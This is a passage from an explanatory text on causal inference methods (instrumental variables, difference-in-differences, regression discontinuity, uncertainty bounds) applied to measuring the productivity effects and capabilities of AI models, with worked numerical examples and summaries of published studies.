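Here the ratio is 5/(0.8 − 0.3) = 10 points. The numerator is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of making the offer. The denominator is the first stage, which is the effect of the offer on AI use. Imbens and Angrist (1994) called the result a local average treatment effect because it is the average effect among only the people whose treatment the instrument changes.

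### Whose effect is it?

A firm deciding whether to buy licences for everyone needs the intention-to-treat effect of 5 points, because some staff would ignore their licence and others would have used AI without one. The 10-point estimate is the effect of using AI on the compliers. If the firm made AI compulsory, neither estimate would be enough, because the result would also depend on the never-takers, whom the trial never observed using AI.

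The trial also doesn't measure how much AI helps the always-takers. They may well include people like the developers who refused to join METR's second trial. Such people may gain more from AI than most.

Some researchers have therefore questioned whether the effect on compliers matters. Imbens quotes the economist Angus Deaton, who found it hard to make any sense of the local average treatment effect, and Pearl, who wondered whether researchers had chosen this group for mathematical convenience. Imbens replies that the method is a second-best solution. He compares this to a medical trial that enrolled only men, where researchers should report the effect for men and admit that they don't know the effect for women.

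The comparison is fair, but Imbens concedes that compliers are harder to identify than men. If someone with an offer uses AI, we can't tell whether they are a complier or an always-taker. Who counts as a complier also depends on the instrument. Some people might start using AI if offered a free licence with two days of training, but not if offered the licence alone, so two valid instruments can give different answers. It makes sense to report the complier effect together with the intention-to-treat effect and the share of each type.

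If there are defiers, who do the opposite of what the instrument encourages, the instrumental variable estimate can no longer be interpreted as an average effect. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Angrist and Imbens, 1995) shows that even a valid instrument doesn't identify any meaningful average effect without some condition on how people respond to it. Chaisemartin notes that the estimate can even be negative when every individual effect is positive.

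For example, suppose 60% of the staff are compliers who gain 2 points from AI, and 10% are defiers who would gain 15 points but stop using it after the security briefing. The rest are always-takers (20%) and never-takers (10%). AI use is again 80% with an offer and 30% without. The offer raises the average grade by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points through the compliers and lowers it by 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 points through the defiers. The Wald estimate is then −0.3/0.5 = −0.6, although AI helps everyone who uses it. A few defiers distort the estimate much less if their effects are similar to the compliers' effects.

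### When the offer does more than change AI use

Suppose people with an offer feel valued and work harder, which adds 1 point to everyone's grade whether they use AI or not. Only 4 of the 5 points then come from AI, and the true effect on compliers is 4/0.5 = 8 points. The Wald estimate is still 10, so it is too high by 2. In general,

bias = direct effect of the instrument / first stage

With a first stage of 0.1, the same extra point from motivation would bias the estimate by 10 points. The trial would find a gap of 0.1 × 8 + 1 = 1.8 points, which gives an estimate of 1.8 / 0.1 = 18 when the true effect is 8.

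*Canonical Research Designs IV* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2023) warns that randomisation doesn't rule this out. Random assignment only makes the groups comparable before they learn their assignment, and can't control what people do afterwards. In medicine, researchers can give the control group a placebo so that patients don't know which group they are in, but people asked to write a report will notice whether they have an AI model to help them.

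Imbens illustrates the problem with a trial in which some doctors, chosen at random, received a letter encouraging them to vaccinate their patients against flu. The letter raised the vaccination rate from 18.9% to 30.8% and lowered flu-related hospitalisation by 1.5 percentage points. By the Wald estimate, vaccination cut the compliers' risk by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 9.0. But the letter may also have led doctors to tell high-risk patients, including those who would have had the vaccine anyway, how to avoid infection. Some of the benefit would then come from this advice.

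Jones, in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, argues that exclusion often fails among always-takers and never-takers in this way. In a trial of AI licences, for example, the licence may give always-takers a stronger model than the one they used privately. If the better model raises their grades by 2 points, it adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points to the gap between the groups and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 points to the estimate.

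Some violations can be detected in the data. If all four conditions hold, anyone who would use AI and finish on time without an offer would also do so with one. The share of people who do both can therefore be lower in the group with the offer only by chance. In the flu trial, the share of patients who were both vaccinated and in hospital fell from 2.16% to 2.11% after the letter, but this drop is far too small to be statistically significant. Passing the test doesn't establish exclusion, because extra motivation from the offer would raise the share of people who both use AI and finish on time, and only a fall would fail the test.

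### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it barely changes the treatment. The Wald estimator then divides by a number close to zero, so a small chance error in that number can greatly change the estimate or reverse its sign. The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume this doesn't happen.

Imbens recounts a famous case in which Angrist and Krueger used quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate how an extra year of schooling affects earnings. School-leaving laws gave people born in different quarters slightly different amounts of schooling. To gain precision, Angrist and Krueger combined quarter of birth with year and state of birth, which produced many weak instruments. Bound, Jaeger and Baker later repeated the analysis with randomly generated quarters of birth and still got narrow confidence intervals, although these instruments contained no information about the effect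 of schooling.

An Anderson–Rubin interval avoids the division. To calculate one for the AI licences, we choose a candidate effect b and subtract b points from the grade of everyone who used AI. If b is the true effect, and the same for everyone, this gives the grade each person would have earned without AI, so the averages of the two groups should differ only by chance. If they differ significantly at the 5% level, we reject b. The 95% interval consists of all the candidate effects we don't reject.

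Suppose an offer raises AI use by only 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 4, and the average grade by 1 point, with a standard error of 0.4. Assume for simplicity that the two errors are independent. The Wald estimate is 10 points. The usual formula gives an interval from about −1 to 21, while the Anderson–Rubin interval runs from 2 to 50. The usual interval includes zero even though the gap in grades is statistically significant. It also leaves out large effects that are consistent with the data.

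If the standard error of the first stage were 6 percentage points instead of 4, we couldn't be sure that the offer changed AI use at all. The Anderson–Rubin confidence set would then include every effect above about 1.9 points. It would also include every effect below −54 points, though these could fit the data only if the offer had reduced AI use. The set is rightly this wide, because the trial provides little information about the size of the effect.

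Anderson–Rubin intervals account only for sampling error. If the exclusion restriction fails, a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value. Weak instruments are therefore dangerous even in very large datasets, because dividing by a small first stage can turn an unnoticeably small direct effect of the instrument on the outcome into a large bias.

### Could anything serve as an instrument for capability?

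Merali randomly assigned people to models to estimate how work changes as models become more capable, but the models also differed in many ways besides capability. An instrument would have to change a model's capability for reasons unrelated to its developer's other choices, and affect people's work only through that capability.

A compute shock is one candidate instrument. Suppose a fire at a chip factory delays deliveries to some developers, who then train their next models with less compute and get lower benchmark scores. The fire has nothing to do with the developers' skill. (Export controls are less convincing, since governments choose whom to restrict.) But a developer that is short of chips may also raise its prices, tighten usage limits or offer a smaller, faster model, all of which affect how much work its customers get done.

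Even without such side effects, a compute shock changes many abilities at once. Suppose the benchmark measures only coding, but customers also need the model to keep track of long tasks. Each point of coding ability adds 0.2 units of work, and each point of long-task ability adds 0.3. The shock lowers both by 10 points, so the benchmark falls by 10 points and work falls by 2 + 3 = 5 units. The Wald ratio is therefore 0.5 units of work per benchmark point. A developer who relied on this ratio would expect a 10-point gain in coding ability alone to add 5 units of work, but it would add only 2.

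The main obstacle to using instruments for capability is that exclusion fails, because compute also affects work through abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure. Better randomisation wouldn't fix this. If a developer trained many models with randomly chosen amounts of compute, independence would hold perfectly and the ratio would still be 0.5. Exclusion could hold if a single general factor lay behind every ability that matters for the work and the benchmark captured that factor, but the leaderboard studies haven't settled how many factors there are.

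The ratio of 0.5 may still predict what another change in compute would do, but that prediction doesn't require an instrument. The researcher can report that the shock cut work by 5 units, which is an intention-to-treat effect and doesn't depend on the exclusion restriction.

Using release timing as an instrument raises similar problems. People who start a task the day after a release have a better model than people who started the day before, but developers choose their release dates, and users may save hard tasks for the new model. A developer can solve these problems by giving the new model to randomly chosen accounts first. That experiment would measure the effect of the release as a whole, but it may not isolate the effect of the model's abilities, because a release often also changes the price, speed, tools and safety restrictions.

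Prompts are the easiest of these candidates to randomise, but a new prompt changes the score without changing the model's ability. The ratio of the change in users' results to the change in score therefore doesn't measure the effect of a more capable model. For example, an instruction to answer with a single letter might raise a multiple-choice score by 5 points and do nothing for users, giving a ratio of 0. An instruction to check every calculation might raise the same score by 5 points and users' results by 4, giving a ratio of 0.8.

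Prompt edits may also violate monotonicity, because the same paraphrase can make a model correctly answer some questions it had missed and miss others it had answered correctly. Using several edits as instruments together makes the condition stricter. Suppose an instruction to reason in steps helps only with arithmetic questions, a worked example helps only with grammar questions, and neither does any harm on its own. If an evaluator replaces the instruction with the example, arithmetic gets worse while grammar gets better, which violates the usual monotonicity condition.

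*A Vector Monotonicity Assumption for Multiple Instruments* (Goff, 2020) proposes a weaker condition, that each instrument must push everyone in the same direction when it changes by itself. The two edits in the example satisfy this condition, but a paraphrase that helps with some questions and hurts with others does not.

A researcher with several candidate instruments can compare their estimates. If the estimate is 0.5 units of work per benchmark point with compute as the instrument and 0.2 with coding data, at least one of them isn't measuring the effect of coding ability alone. Sheth and colleagues use agreement between instruments as indirect evidence that they are valid. The evidence is weak when the instruments are similar, because two compute shocks would both give 0.5 and share the same bias.

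Proposing an instrument is much easier than defending it. Researchers studying civil conflict used rainfall as an instrument for economic activity until critics pointed out that rainfall could be linked to conflict in other ways. Sheth and colleagues asked five language models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, to suggest instruments for five questions where an earlier instrument had been discredited. Four of the models suggested the discredited instrument for at least four of the five questions.

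### Document source as an instrument for perplexity

Exclusion can fail even when researchers create the instrument themselves, as happened in a study of search systems. Many of these systems use a retriever, a model that scores each document's relevance to a query. Retrievers often score a document higher after a language model has rewritten it, even if the meaning hasn't changed. *Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the document's perplexity, which tends to be lower for machine-written text because such text is more predictable to a language model.

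Comparing documents with high and low perplexity wouldn't show whether perplexity matters, because a document's subject is a confounder. Casual conversations are more predictable than research papers and are relevant to different queries. Wang and colleagues therefore had Llama 2 rewrite human-written documents, and used each document's source, human or machine, as the instrument.

The effect was estimated by two-stage least squares. The first stage predicts each document's perplexity from its source alone. The second estimates how the relevance score changes with this predicted perplexity. With a single two-valued instrument, the result equals the Wald ratio.

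For the retriever TAS-B on the DL19 collection, rewriting documents lowered their perplexity by 0.44 on the study's scale, and the estimated effect of perplexity on the relevance score was −0.81 per unit. This implies that rewritten documents scored about 0.44 × 0.81 ≈ 0.36 higher. Across six retrievers and three collections, 16 of the 18 main estimates were negative, and ten of these were statistically significant. Neither of the two positive estimates was statistically significant.

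Relevance holds because machine rewriting clearly lowers perplexity. Independence is plausible because each document has a human and a machine version, so a text's source is unrelated to its subject. Human judges compared 360 pairs and found both versions equally relevant to the query in 356. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it would have been better to check more carefully for changes in meaning.

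The exclusion assumption, that rewriting affects the relevance score only by lowering perplexity, is much harder to accept. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* that machine versions also contain rarer words and are often shorter. When they lengthened the machine versions, retrievers trained on relevance judgements still preferred them, but the size of the preference changed. Length therefore can't explain why these retrievers favour machine text, but its effect on their scores is enough to violate exclusion.

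If length and word choice accounted for half of TAS-B's 0.36-point preference, the effect of perplexity would be about −0.41 instead of −0.81. The data on source, perplexity and scores would be the same, so two-stage least squares would still give −0.81.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested the explanation more directly. They measured perplexity with each retriever's own encoder and checked how often the version with lower perplexity received the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the scores, this should happen in well over half of the pairs. It happened in about half or fewer, such as 42.2% for the retriever Contriever on a collection of scientific claims. This counts against perplexity as the main explanation, but it doesn't refute the original result, because Wang and colleagues measured perplexity differently.

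Which version a retriever ranks higher also depends on its training. Before training on relevance judgements, Contriever tended to rank the human versions higher in both collections that Xion and Nejdl tested. After training on MS MARCO, a standard set of queries and relevant passages, it tended to rank the machine versions higher. The documents and their perplexity under a fixed language model stayed the same, but the Wald ratio would have changed sign.

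According to Huang and colleagues, passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to have lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the others. A retriever can learn to treat both as signs of relevance, and machine-written text has both. Rewriting may therefore affect the score in several ways, of which perplexity is only one.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several sampling temperatures. Lower temperatures gave lower perplexity and higher relevance scores. For ANCE, another retriever, the correlations between average perplexity and average relevance score were stronger than −0.8. Since a machine wrote all the versions, the general features of machine writing can't explain this pattern.

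But temperature is a much weaker instrument than source. Between temperatures of 0 and 0.6, the perplexity gap between human and machine versions changed by only 0.01 to 0.03, compared with about 0.4 for rewriting itself. Even a slight effect of temperature on length or word choice would therefore cause a large bias.

Wang and colleagues also used their estimates to correct the retrievers, by subtracting the supposed effect of perplexity from each score. This usually reduced the preference for machine text and sometimes reversed it. That doesn't show that perplexity caused the preference, because subtracting almost anything that distinguishes machine text from human text would lower the machine versions' scores. Huang and colleagues reduced the preference without using perplexity, by removing the part of each document's numerical representation that best separated the two kinds of text.

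The study is good evidence that rewriting raises many retrievers' scores, which may be enough for someone who wants to know whether search systems disadvantage human authors. But the estimate is a poor guide for a writer who hopes to rank higher by making their sentences more predictable.

### One benchmark as an instrument for another

Instruments can also correct for measurement error, a use Imbens treats as a separate subject. An instrument used this way doesn't need to change anything. One benchmark can serve as an instrument for another if both measure the same capability and their errors are unrelated.

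Suppose capability C has a variance of 4 across models, and the outcome is Y = C plus unrelated noise, so the true slope is 1. The first benchmark score is S₁ = C + e₁, where the error e₁ has a variance of 1. S₁ has a covariance of 4 with Y and a variance of 5, so an ordinary regression of Y on S₁ gives a slope of 4/5 = 0.8. The slope is flatter because the error makes models' scores more spread out than their capabilities.

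Now add a second benchmark, S₂ = C + e₂, with an independent error of the same size. For an instrument with many values, the ratio of covariances takes the place of the Wald ratio:

slope = Cov(S₂, Y) / Cov(S₂, S₁) = 4/4 = 1

The errors drop out because e₂ is unrelated to both e₁ and the outcome, so the numerator and the denominator contain only the capability that the two benchmarks share.

A buyer who has seen only the first score should use the slope of 0.8 to predict the outcome, because a high score is partly luck. The slope of 1.0 is the right one for estimating how the outcome varies with capability itself.

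The correction is incomplete if the benchmarks share errors. With a covariance of 0.5 between e₁ and e₂, the slope is 4/(4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.89. Shared errors are likely when both tests use the same question format, system prompt or judge. An evaluator can split one benchmark at random and use one half as an instrument for the other. This corrects for random error from the selection of questions, but not for errors from the format and settings, which both halves share. Two benchmarks with different formats and graders are a better choice, as long as they measure the same capability.

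Using a second benchmark also doesn't correct for confounding. Suppose developers of more capable models also provide better customer support. Let D be the contribution of support to the outcome, so that Y = C + D plus noise, and let C and D have a covariance of 2. The effect of raising capability alone is still 1. Ordinary regression now gives (4 + 2)/5 = 1.2, and the second benchmark gives (4 + 2)/4 = 1.5. The second estimate is further from the true effect because measurement error had lowered the first one, offsetting part of the upward bias from confounding.

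## What do natural experiments add?

A natural experiment is an event or rule outside the researcher's control that assigns a treatment almost as if at random. *Conceptualising Natural and Quasi Experiments in Public Health* (de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example, John Snow's study of cholera in London. One water company had moved its intake pipe to a cleaner source and another had not. It was more or less a matter of chance which of the two supplied a given house, so Snow could learn about the water's effect by comparing their customers' death rates.

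Inference from a natural experiment depends on knowing how the treatment was assigned. De Vocht and colleagues mention a fast-food chain that chose to print calories on its menus. This is a weaker case because the chain's customers may differ from other chains' customers in unmeasured ways. Comparing firms that chose to adopt AI early with other firms raises the same problem.

Some natural experiments provide an instrument. Others call for one of two designs, difference-in-differences or regression discontinuity.

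### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a firm gives a coding agent to its Lisbon office in June but not to its Oslo office. Developers in Lisbon finish 20 tasks a month each before June and 30 afterwards. In Oslo the number rises from 15 to 19. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(30 − 20) − (19 − 15) = 6 tasks a month

Comparing Lisbon with its own past puts the agent's effect at 10 tasks, but that figure includes the effect of whatever raised output in both offices. Comparing the two offices after June gives 11 tasks, which includes the lead Lisbon already had.

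The estimate relies on parallel trends, the assumption that Lisbon's average would have risen by the same 4 tasks as Oslo's if it hadn't received the agent. The offices can start at different levels. Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the treatment. This helps, but it can't rule out another change at the same time as the treatment. If Lisbon also got a better manager in June, the 6 tasks include the manager's effect.

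The assumption also depends on the scale. Oslo's output grew by 27%. If Lisbon's output had grown by the same percentage without the agent, rather than by the same number of tasks, it would have reached 25.3 tasks, and the agent's effect would be only 4.7 tasks.

A second assumption is that the treatment has no effect before it starts. If developers in Lisbon put off work in May because they knew the agent was coming, the low figure for May would inflate the estimate.

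### How long does a model remember a passage?

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used difference-in-differences to study what language models memorise. They define memorisation as how much training on a passage changes a model's ability to predict it. The direct way to measure this is to train a second model without the passage, as researchers do when they plant leaks. Lesci and colleagues avoided training a second model by using Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published the training data in the order it was used, along with checkpoints (copies of each model saved during training).

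The treated group is passages the model trained on between two checkpoints, and the comparison group is passages it never trained on. Suppose the log-probability of the treated passages rises by 5 between the checkpoints, while that of the comparison passages rises by 3 because the model is getting better at predicting text in general. The effect of memorisation is then the difference, 2.

Lesci and colleagues followed 14,300 training passages and 2,000 unused ones through 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and kept it for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had forgotten many of the passages they were trained on, and they remembered the most recent ones best. Lesci and colleagues suspect this is because the learning rate falls during training, so later updates overwrite less.

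They also found that the pattern of memorisation in a model with 410 million parameters predicted the pattern in the largest model. That is encouraging for anyone extrapolating from small models, but they measured the match with a correlation, which can be high even when the amounts of memorisation differ.

The parallel trends assumption is easy to believe here because Pythia's developers shuffled the data, so the model was trained on the passages in random order. Subtracting the earlier difference still helps if the two sets of passages differ slightly, for example because the developers removed duplicates from only one set.

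The study measures how well a model predicts a text. Experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a leak can change this prediction a lot while barely changing the benchmark score. The study's results are therefore more useful for judging how long a leak stays in a model than for estimating how many points it adds.

### Just inside the vocabulary

Regression discontinuity uses a rule that gives a treatment to everyone on one side of a cutoff. Suppose a firm gives AI licences to staff with at least five years' service. People with slightly less than five years should be much like people with slightly more, so a jump in output at five years is probably due to the licence. A researcher fits a line to the outcomes on each side and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

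This requires continuity at the cutoff, meaning that average outcomes would have changed smoothly there if the treatment had been the same on both sides. Continuity fails if staff also get a pay rise after five years, or if managers can make exceptions for staff they favour. Even when continuity holds, the estimate applies only to people near the cutoff and may be wrong for someone with twenty years' service.

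Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, found such a rule inside language models. A model reads text in pieces from a fixed vocabulary. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model reads it as one piece, and otherwise as two or more, such as "he" and "llo". A common algorithm builds the vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces and adding the result. It stops at a vocabulary size chosen in advance, such as 32,000 pieces. The last piece added and the first one left out are therefore almost equally frequent.

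Lesci and colleagues ran the algorithm past the limit to see which pieces would have come next. They then compared the probabilities that a trained model gave to the characters in pieces on either side, using a window of 5,000 pieces around the limit. In a 57-million-parameter model, the average log-probability at the limit was −7.72 for pieces in the vocabulary and −10.60 for pieces outside it. This gap of 2.88 corresponds to a probability about 18 times as high for pieces in the vocabulary. In an 850-million-parameter model, the gap was about 1, which corresponds to a probability about 2.7 times as high.

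The estimates were unstable with fewer than 500 pieces in the window but became stable with at least 1,000 on each side. The gaps were similar in models with 340 million and 850 million parameters, so the effect may persist in larger models, though both are far smaller than current frontier models.

The finding matters for tests that score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability. One answer may get a higher probability partly because it is a single token.

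Both studies are credible because the researchers knew the assignment rule exactly. A shuffle determined when Pythia was trained on each passage, and a frequency ranking with a preset limit determined which pieces entered the vocabulary. Nobody chose which pieces fell just inside the limit based on how well they expected the model to predict them. Rules like this are harder to find outside model development, and even there the details may be secret. Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models for the tokenisation study because developers rarely publish the pieces that missed the limit.

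### Before and after a training cutoff

The date when a model's training data end looks like another useful cutoff, because the model may have seen test questions published before it but not those published afterwards. If the model's accuracy drops at the cutoff, contamination seems the obvious explanation.

The questions also change over time. A mathematics competition may get harder from one year to the next, or a news quiz may turn to subjects that the model knows less about. Comparing only questions published within a few weeks of the cutoff would reduce this problem, but few benchmarks have enough such questions. The cutoff may also be imprecise, since the date a developer gives doesn't show exactly which documents are in the training data.

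Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran into these problems in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* They gave a model the machine-learning papers on a topic up to a certain month and asked it for five research ideas. A forecast counted as a hit if another language model judged that at least one idea matched a paper from the following months. To look for contamination, they compared periods that GPT-4.1 might have seen in training with later ones. The hit rate was 0.7436 for the earlier periods and 0.7276 for the later ones, a difference of 0.016 (95% interval −0.053 to 0.085).

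Li and colleagues say that the interval can't bound the effect of contamination, so we can't conclude that contamination added at most 0.085. The interval covers only sampling error, but the two groups of forecasts also differed in how many earlier papers the model could read, how many later papers could match its ideas, and possibly how difficult the topics were. Suppose the later periods had more papers to match, and this alone raised their hit rate by 0.10. Exposure would then have added 0.116 to the earlier periods' hit rate, which is outside the interval.

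A second model with a later training cutoff could serve as a comparison group. Suppose the first model's accuracy falls from 60% on old questions to 50% on new ones, while the second model, which may have seen both sets, falls from 64% to 60%. If the new questions are harder by the same amount for both models, and the second model gained equally from exposure to each set, exposure accounts for 6 points of the first model's 10-point drop. This parallel-trends assumption may fail if the second model is better at hard questions. For their own benchmark, Li and colleagues recommend the simpler solution of saving the forecasts before the papers exist.

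### When a country loses access

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT removed access to the tool across the country at short notice. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares the daily output of programmers in Italy and in other European countries before and after the ban's announcement. The data cover more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

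After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) found no significant overall effect in the short period studied. This revises the conclusion of an earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), that the ban briefly reduced productivity.

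Because the ban was sudden, programmers probably didn't prepare for it, and their output probably didn't cause it. But all the treated users lived in Italy, so a strike or public holiday there could have affected them all at once, and having thousands of users doesn't remove that risk. Some may also have got round the ban or switched to another AI tool. The study therefore estimates the effect of the ban, which may be smaller than the effect of losing AI altogether.

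An outage is a similar event on a smaller scale. Users don't choose when it happens, but heavy demand may cause it, and demand may be heavy because everyone is busy. Users may also postpone work until the service returns, so a researcher should count what they finish afterwards as well as during the outage. Neither a ban nor an outage shows how people would work if they had never had AI, because they have already built their habits around it.

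### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

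The order makes a poor natural experiment because it reached everyone on the same day, so there was no comparison group. He and colleagues instead relied on developers having started to use AI in different months. They compared each developer's change in output with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. The main analysis included 564 developers, 113 of whom never used the company's AI coding tools.

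The size of the effect depends on the comparison:

| How the estimate treats time and comparison groups | Average change after starting to use AI |
|---|---|
| One adjustment for all months after the order | +42% |
| A separate adjustment for every month | +22% |
| Only developers who haven't started yet as the comparison, Callaway–Sant'Anna method | +18% (not significant) |
| The same comparison group, Borusyak method | +14% (p < 0.10) |

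The last two methods exist because early adopters whose output is still growing are a bad comparison group for later adopters. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect, because they attribute the company's rapid growth in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. That may be true, but it can't be checked with data from one company where nearly everyone was using AI by then.

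Their main estimate is larger, at 1.46 times the output without AI. It combines a jump of about 12% when a developer starts using AI with a gain that grows as the developer accumulates AI-written code. Most of the increase comes from the second part. He and colleagues call that part an association, because productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster. The 12% is better supported, though developers chose when to start using AI and may have started when a busy project began.

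He et al. conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. The lower number applies if none of the growth shared by all developers was due to AI, and the higher number applies if all of it was. The lower number isn't a safe minimum, because it includes the gain from accumulated use.

Code review changed at the same time. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers who didn't use AI may have written less code because they had to review more of their colleagues', so the estimate may overstate how useful AI was.

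He and colleagues also checked whether the target had led developers to split their work into smaller pull requests. The median size instead rose from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share of pull requests that undo earlier changes did not increase. These checks make it unlikely that developers just gamed the target, but they don't measure how useful the additional code was.

### More code, but few more releases

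Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked software work through later stages, closer to the user. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone. The basic unit of coding activity is the commit, a saved bundle of changes.

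They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Developers without a visible AI tool in the same year would have been a doubtful comparison group, because many may have used AI privately. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Each column shows what that generation adds:

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
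|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated |

Together, the three generations raised commits by about 180% but releases by only about 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the 30% leaves out autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Autocomplete and interactive agents alone raised commits by about 140%. The release estimates also come from a much smaller group, because Demirer and colleagues could include only developers who had released something shortly before adopting the tool.

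They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. If AI writes code faster but people still have to review it, test it and decide what to release, the gains shrink at each stage. The company that He and colleagues studied had a similar bottleneck in code review.

People often try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so their output could rise even if the tool didn't help. Demirer and colleagues tested for this bias with two products that contain no AI. Activity jumped after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, but the increase didn't last. After developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, commits showed a lasting rise of 23%. Even if all of that 23% were bias, it would explain only a small part of the 109% rise for interactive agents.

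The comparison developers come from the year before, so they didn't live through the same events. If something other than AI made programmers more active in 2025 than in 2024, the estimates include its effect. The flat trends before adoption make this less likely but can't rule it out.

More releases don't necessarily mean more use. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly the same between 2024 and 2025. This trend has no comparison group, and the flat number of ratings may reflect users' limited attention as much as the quality of the apps. Still, it is a reason not to use commits as a surrogate for software that people want.

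### Access or capability?

Most of these events changed whether people used AI, so they can't show what a better model would add. A trial that compares one model with none has the same limitation.

Both studies of programmers tried to find out from model releases, and they reached different results. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who had adopted the agent Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Claude Code's effect on their commits fell and then levelled off under the models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose model didn't change, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the rise came mainly from better models rather than practice.

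He and colleagues tested whether developers who used AI pulled further ahead of those who didn't after each of three model releases, including Opus 4.5. They found no significant additional gain after any release. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was close to zero, but all the estimates were imprecise, partly because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release.

The results don't necessarily conflict. Everyone in the Claude Code group got Opus 4.5 at the same time, so the rise could partly reflect other changes in late 2025, such as improvements to the agent's software. He and colleagues removed the effects of changes that affected all developers in a given month, which also removed any benefit of new models that all developers shared, for example through automated code review. Their data also don't record which model each developer used.

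To isolate the effect of capability, researchers need two groups that both have AI, one of which gets the newer model later. This could happen if legal checks delayed a release in one country by two months. Researchers could then use difference-in-differences to compare users of the new model with users of the old one. Parallel trends would be more plausible for these two groups than for people who chose AI and people who avoided it. The estimate would still include the effects of any change in price or speed that came with the new model.

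## How are conservative uncertainty bounds set?

Most of the intervals in these studies cover only sampling error, which comes from observing a limited number of tasks, people or training runs. Capability estimates can also have identification error, which arises when the data fit several answers and the researcher chooses one by assuming, for example, that no confounder remains. Transfer error arises when people apply an estimate to a newer model, different users or different tasks.

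Adding test items reduces only the sampling error. A benchmark with a million questions can precisely measure how often a model answers such questions correctly with a given prompt, but not how well the model would do with better tools. A conservative bound has to allow for all three errors and should err in the direction that does less harm.

### How much do 200 tasks tell us?

Suppose an agent attempts 200 independent tasks and scores 0 or 1 on each. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed success rate differs from the true rate by t or more after n tasks:

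P(error ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

If we set the right-hand side to 5% and solve for t, we get √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 9.6 percentage points for 200 tasks. The more familiar normal approximation has a half-width of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or 6.9 points if the agent succeeds half the time. Hoeffding's interval is wider because it holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1 and for any sample size. Using four times as many tasks halves the width of both intervals.

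The normal approximation fails near 0% and 100%. If an agent fails in all of 100 runs, the formula gives a success rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty. To get a proper upper limit, let p be the true success rate. The chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100, and this equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a model fails all 100 test runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3%, because any rate above that would have produced at least one success with more than 95% probability. With 50 runs, the bound is 5.8%, which Mansouri and Arai (2026) calculate in the same way in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*. Even a 3% success rate may be too high for a dangerous task if attackers can keep trying, because another 100 attempts would include at least one success with 95% probability.

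The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 100 runs are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and an agent that can do a task succeeds at it every time. The evaluator then has only ten independent results, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. If attempts at the same task tend to agree but don't always, the limit lies between 3% and 26%. If all ten tasks depend on one skill, such as using a particular debugger, the evaluator may have only one independent result, for which the limit is 95%.

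### Runs that nobody scored

Missing results create an identification problem. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 100 times and records 20 successes and 65 failures, but the other 15 runs have no score because the software crashed. The success rate is 20% if all 15 would have failed and 35% if all 15 would have succeeded, so the rate for these 100 runs must lie in that range, whatever caused the crashes.

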